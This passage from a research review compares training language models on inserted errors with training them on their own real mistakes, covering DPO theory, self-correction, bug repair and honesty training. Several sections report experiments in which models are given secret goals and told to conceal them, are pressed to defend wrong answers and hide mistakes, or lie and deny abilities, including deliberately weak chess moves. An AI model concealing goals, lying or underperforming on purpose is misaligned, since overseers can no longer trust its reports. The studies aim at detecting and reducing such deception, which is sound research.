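*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a proof for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a worse teacher. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher agree with the true classifier, where 1 is perfect agreement. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their parameters that point away from the truth, which represent their errors.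 The student improves, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r) > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers, and the second is noise from their errors. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated sets of errors point in almost perpendicular directions, so the noise is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% will improve a student that is 80% accurate. On this account, the rejected errors don't have to resemble the student's own, which supports using staged errors or another model's mistakes.

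The same formula shows what happens when a teacher shares the student's errors. With these accuracies and unrelated errors, the left side is about 0.10. If the rejected teacher makes errors in exactly the student's direction, $e_0 \cdot e_r$ is large and positive, and the left side rises to 0.55. If the chosen teacher shares the student's errors instead, the left side falls to −0.29 and the condition fails. So even in a theory that allows for unrelated errors, the best rejected responses contain the student's own mistakes. A language model is far more complicated than a linear classifier, but the result could carry over because the reason for it is simple: when the student moves away from a teacher that shares its mistakes, it also moves away from those mistakes.

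### What each experiment changed

None of these experiments trained a language model twice on the same chosen responses, using its own confirmed mistakes as the rejected responses in one run and deliberately instructed errors in the other, with the mistakes isolated equally well in both. RISE comes closest to this comparison.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
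| *SeaPO* | Prompts and chosen responses | Rejected responses | Other models' answers, or inserted errors |
| Xu and colleagues (RISE) | Problems and source of the correct solutions | Rejected responses, and whether DPO compares solutions or steps | The model's own mistakes, or inserted errors |
| Setlur and colleagues | The task | Use of wrong solutions, and how precisely training locates the bad step | The model's own mistakes |
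| Lai and colleagues | Rejected step | Chosen step, from the model or GPT-4 | The model's own mistakes |
| Tajwar and colleagues | The task | Sampling from the policy, and use of a negative gradient | Policy's samples, or existing data |
| *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* | Preference model | Both responses | Policy's samples, or other models' answers |
| Pan and colleagues, quality test | One side of the pair | Quality of the other side | Existing answers of varying quality |
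| Pan and colleagues, mixing test | Average quality of chosen responses | Share of on-policy data | Other models' answers, with or without policy's samples |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, main test | Prompts and starting model | Both responses | Answers by small models, or the Tülu 3 data |

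## Experiments outside preference training that vary the origin of the error

Some of the closest comparisons between staged and real errors come from outside preference training. Most use supervised training, in which a model learns to write a given text without also being trained away from a rejected answer. They show what a model can learn from different kinds of error, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO.

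In several of these experiments, the model reads a mistake and learns to write what should come after it, such as a correction or an admission. Such experiments can measure how well this behavior transfers from staged errors to real ones, but not how far lowering the probability of a staged error would also lower the probability of a real one.

### Teaching a model to correct inserted errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried to teach small models to notice and correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. The idea came from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on perfect driving drifted to the edge of its lane because it had rarely seen how to get back. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training.

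The language models, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, multiplied four-digit numbers or solved 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, writing out every step. For each task, the researchers trained one copy of each model on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The researchers masked the loss on the wrong steps, so the errors appeared in the model's context but the model wasn't trained to produce them.

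To make the errors realistic, they first studied the mistakes that trained models made, then wrote a program to imitate them. In multiplication, half of the errors in addition steps came from wrongly adding or leaving out a carry, and most of the others changed one or two digits. In the coverage test described earlier, the program reproduced 95–99% of the models' real multiplication errors at least once. For about 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, more than 15% of the program's draws matched exactly.

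Wu and colleagues tested the models by cutting off a solution just after its first error and having the model continue. The real errors came from the copy trained on correct solutions, so they were the errors of a closely related model, not quite those of the tested model itself.

| Model and task | What the model did | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised the error | 94% | 8% |
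| gemma-3, multiplication | Recognised the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

The models learned to correct the program's errors but mostly failed to correct real ones. The share of problems they solved rose by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but did not rise for gemma-3.

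The researchers also tried prompting language models to insert more realistic errors, which is closer to what SeaPO does. In early experiments, the models often generated text stating that a mistake was being made, or generated mistakes that looked unnatural. Careful examples in the prompt might have helped, but writing them began to resemble writing the program.

### Why covering the real errors wasn't enough

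The 95–99% figure describes which errors the program could produce, but the program inserted them at random steps, whereas a model's own errors occur at steps that are difficult for it. If a model gets 49 of every 50 steps right, 98% of randomly inserted errors fall on steps it can do, and it can detect them because the written step differs from the one it would have written. A real error falls on a step the model has just got wrong, so the same comparison may find no difference. Of the five respects of resemblance, the inserted errors matched real ones well in type and wording, but probably not in place or confidence.

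Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation. Real errors depend on their context, and a model that has learned to correct errors from one distribution doesn't reliably correct errors from another. They also considered whether checking a step is as hard as doing it, which is plausible for multiplication but not for Sudoku, where recognition fell to 8% even though anyone can check a move against the rules. Changing the sampling randomness or the weight on the correction steps made little difference.

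These tests rule out some alternatives, but they don't vary the context of the errors, so they don't test the explanation directly. The researchers also measured coverage only for multiplication, but the largest drop was in Sudoku, where the inserted errors may also have differed from the real ones in type.

A direct test would be to train the model on corrections of its real errors. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) ran a small pilot of this kind in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems from two Qwen3 models and had GPT-5.6-Sol mark the error in each. A copy of the model that could see a worked solution then continued from the error, and they kept only the continuations that repaired it.

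Training on these corrections made the models better at predicting corrections of new mistakes, but didn't reliably make them better at recovering from those mistakes. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on corrections alone, its average on five competition tests fell by 7.25 points. A control showed that the drop came from the corrections, not from the faulty reasoning before them. The pilot had only 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the untrained models already succeeded on 86–92% of attempts, so it could easily have missed an improvement. Still, it gives no sign that replacing inserted errors with real ones would have made the method work.

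Real errors may work better within reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from a model's wrong solution and keep its reasoning up to the point of failure. The model then diagnoses and corrects the error, using one of its own correct solutions as a guide. Adding the resulting texts to reinforcement learning gave better results on three sets of competition problems than methods that don't build such corrections, for the same number of training steps. Because those methods lack the corrections altogether, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the errors' origin.

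A different explanation for the drop is that real errors are harder to correct, whatever the training data. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates models that can't correct an error from those that merely don't by putting the same inserted error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, 14 open models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. They had the necessary knowledge but often didn't apply it to their own text. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections closed 76% of this gap, and adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89%.

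Real mistakes were much harder for models to catch. When Tsui moved models' own uncorrected mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rest may be mistakes that the models can't detect. This suggests a simpler explanation for the multiplication results. Inserted errors can teach a model to check its work, but checking helps little if the model gets the same wrong answer again. Qwen2.5's output sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

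A further control, in which a program inserts errors at exactly the steps the model tends to get wrong, would help decide between the explanations. If the model missed these errors too, the difficulty of the steps would explain the drop, and the origin of the errors would matter little.

An experiment with instructed errors also led a model to correct itself more often without giving better answers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers that began off topic, acknowledged the error and then answered the question. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on only the correction part. It made second attempts more often when trained on more of these examples, but its success rate didn't rise. During the test, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to push it off topic, which may have limited its second attempts regardless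 of the quality of the training.

### Bugs made on purpose and by accident

*BugPilot* comes closer to isolating the effect of instructing a model to err, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, made both the instructed and the accidental bugs. Sonwane and colleagues also used the two kinds of bug to train other models. They had Claude try to fix each bug, then trained the other models to imitate its successful attempts.

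Qwen3-32B was first trained on 5,621 repairs of bugs from existing datasets. Separate copies were then trained on about 1,200 further repairs each, with a different source for each copy. Each model attempted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, three times.

| Source of the further bugs | Average solved | Solved in all three runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
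| Instructed bugs | 49.9% | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% | 39.4% | 64.4% |
| Reversed human edits (R2E-Gym) | 50.7% | 36.6% | 63.6% |
| Mostly rule-based or rewritten code (SWE-smith) | 50.5% | 36.6% | 64.6% |

Training on repairs of accidental bugs raised the average by 2.1 points, or about ten issues, while training on repairs of instructed bugs did not raise it. The two models solved almost the same share of issues at least once. Most of the difference arose because the model trained on accidental bugs more often solved an issue on every attempt.

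The advantage is small. By a rough calculation from these figures, it is about twice the standard error from the randomness of the test runs alone, and another training run could shift it further. Accidental bugs also failed to help a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, whose average went from 41.1% to 40.4%. (Reinforcement learning on accidental bugs raised it to 42.2%, but the researchers didn't report the same training on instructed bugs.)

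Even if the advantage is real, the lack of an instruction may not be the cause, because the two sets of bugs also differ in type, size and difficulty, as shown earlier. The accidental bugs were harder for Claude to fix, but GPT-4o fixed more of them (18.5%) than of the instructed ones (13.4%), so difficulty depends partly on the model doing the repairs. A fairer comparison would match the two sets on all three properties.

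Claude rather than Qwen produced the accidental bugs, so the experiment can't show whether a model learns more from its own errors. Sonwane and colleagues suggest that future work use bugs produced by the model being trained, partly because stronger models may stop introducing bugs when they add features.

### Training a model to admit wrong answers

Research on honesty has produced a result in the opposite direction. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The first answer is correct in half of the conversations and wrong in the rest.

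The researchers then gave the model secret goals, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep them confidential. When they asked about secret goals directly, the trained model nearly always admitted to having one (F1 score of 0.98), while the original model never did.

GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and apparently both answers to each, so the wrong answers were close to instructed errors. But the training also taught the model to write these wrong answers, whereas DPO would make them less likely. When Li and colleagues trained on the admissions alone, most of the effect on secret goals disappeared. Part of the effect returned when the conversations with wrong answers included an instruction to answer falsely.

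A serious side effect of the training is that the model starts to give wrong answers to questions it can answer. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tried to remove this side effect by having the model admit to its own mistakes instead. They sampled ten answers from GPT-4.1 to each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and kept the questions it got right 40–80% of the time. One training set used the model's own wrong answers. The other used wrong options that hadn't appeared in any of the ten samples. The sets had the same questions, format and phrasing, and differed only in the choice of wrong answer.

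(The two papers use "on-policy" differently. Li and colleagues apply it to wrong answers that the model learns to write during training. Chaurasia and colleagues call such answers off-policy if the untrained model wouldn't have given them, which matches the usage here.)

To measure honesty under pressure, Chaurasia and colleagues presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own and instructed the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake. They then asked the model whether the answer was truthful. *Discrimination* is the percentage of wrong answers the model called untruthful minus the percentage of right answers it called untruthful. A separate test used factual questions that the untrained model could answer.

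| Wrong answers in training | Discrimination under pressure to conceal | Errors on questions the untrained model got right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 5 | 11% |
| Answers it never gave | 48 | 48% |

The model trained on its own mistakes did no better under this pressure than the untrained model. It did still admit mistakes when given a milder instruction to defend its answer, which stopped the untrained model from doing so. The gap between the two kinds of training was wider in conversations where the model played a tutor with a secret goal. Training on answers the model never gave produced nearly perfect detection in these conversations, while training on its own mistakes did far worse.

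Using the model's own mistakes largely solved the problem of factual errors. The resulting 11% is close to the 9% reported for the untrained model, though the post elsewhere gives that figure as essentially zero.

### Why the model's own mistakes taught less honesty

A natural explanation is that the model treats its own mistakes as true, so training it to call them false would teach it to contradict what it treats as true. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They chose hard questions on which GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Training it to call those answers false produced little honesty about secret goals. Much of the honesty returned when they trained it to call the wrong answers true and the right answers false, in line with its usual answers.

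Chaurasia and colleagues tested the explanation by varying how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer. They used two equally difficult training sets, in which the wrong answers made up an average of 13% and 65% of the model's samples. The two resulting models detected secret goals about equally well, and both remained far below the one trained on answers it never gave. How strongly the model favoured the wrong answer therefore made little difference within this range, but the test was small and used only one evaluation. It also required harder questions than the main experiment, because when a wrong answer makes up 65% of the samples, the correct one can make up at most 35%.

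They also tested whether the model trained on its own mistakes had only learned to reject whatever it had written. If so, it should have rejected its own wrong answers but not unfamiliar ones. But both trained models rejected 89% of unfamiliar wrong answers. The model trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model. Despite doing better at the task it had practised, it was still less honest about secret goals than the other model.

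The researchers tentatively suggest that honesty transfers when a model's reports match its beliefs. This explanation fits the experiment on hard questions but fits poorly with their finding that the strength of belief hardly mattered.

Another possibility is that unfamiliar wrong answers change the model more. Li and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 to give false answers, without any admissions, cut the accuracy of its later admissions from 99% to 72%. Training on admissions then has more to repair, so it might change the model more broadly. If so, the honesty and the factual errors have the same source, so it would be hard to get one without the other.

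All these results come from one model, GPT-4.1, and largely from a single training run per condition. The wrong answers were options from a multiple-choice test, not errors that a model was instructed to write. "Never gave" means never in ten samples, but an answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample would be absent from all ten about 60% of the time.

### Training on a model's own lies

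Training a model on its own output doesn't guarantee that what it learns will generalise either. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, trained models to detect their own lies. Earlier detectors had often failed on new kinds of lie, possibly because they had learned from text the model would not have written.

The researchers collected lies in 12 settings. In some, a model played a company spokesperson, and in others it denied an ability it had. They compared what the model said under pressure with what it said when asked neutrally, and counted a contradiction as a possible lie. They then trained Gemma-3 models on half of the types of lies and tested them on all of the types.

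Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truthful answer, where 0.5 is guessing. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but AUROC reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types. Larger models often did better with a prompt and no training. Combining more types of lie in the training data didn't improve transfer.

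The detectors seem to have learned surface features of each setting. Training on one kind of denied ability helped with another kind, in which a model deliberately chose a bad move in chess positions, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Noisy labels may also have limited the detectors, since a GPT-5 judge with access to the correct answers changed about a quarter of the original labels.

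Some of these lies aren't naturally occurring errors in the sense used here, because the prompts explicitly told the model to lie. Hopkins and colleagues also don't report a matched detector trained only on other models' lies, so the model's own lies may still have been the better training data, even though they weren't enough to teach a general ability to detect lying.

### Correcting a mistake and teaching a disposition

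The experiments on inserted errors and on admissions set the models different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. To correct a multiplication, a model has to find an error in a step that it has just got wrong. In the honesty tests, the model already had the relevant information, and training changed how it used that information. Its secret goal was in its instructions, and even the untrained model readily disowned wrong answers when nothing in the prompt discouraged it.

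To correct a mistake, training data must cover the situations in which the model makes it and show the right answer there. Realistic errors are valuable for this because they identify those situations. But a disposition that should apply in many situations, such as admitting falsehoods, can be taught with errors the model would never make, provided they are clear examples of the general rule.

However, what a model learns from clear examples may not generalize. The lie detectors had thousands of examples and still learned features specific to each setting. A trained disposition can also generalize too broadly or come with an unwanted one. GPT-4.1, for example, learned to admit its false answers but also to give more of them.

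A DPO pair could correct a specific error or have a broader effect on what the model attends to. Suppose a developer rejects the claim that the cook cleans, coats and fries the chillies all at once. The pair is of little use for correcting that claim if the model never makes it, but it could still make the model pay more attention to the order of events. Kulkarni and Fazli's cross-frame pairs improved answers about time nearly as much as their temporal pairs did, which hints at a broader effect of this kind.

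But the model might learn only to avoid the phrase "at the same time", or to describe every set of actions as a sequence. Testing for that would require videos in which two people act at the same time.
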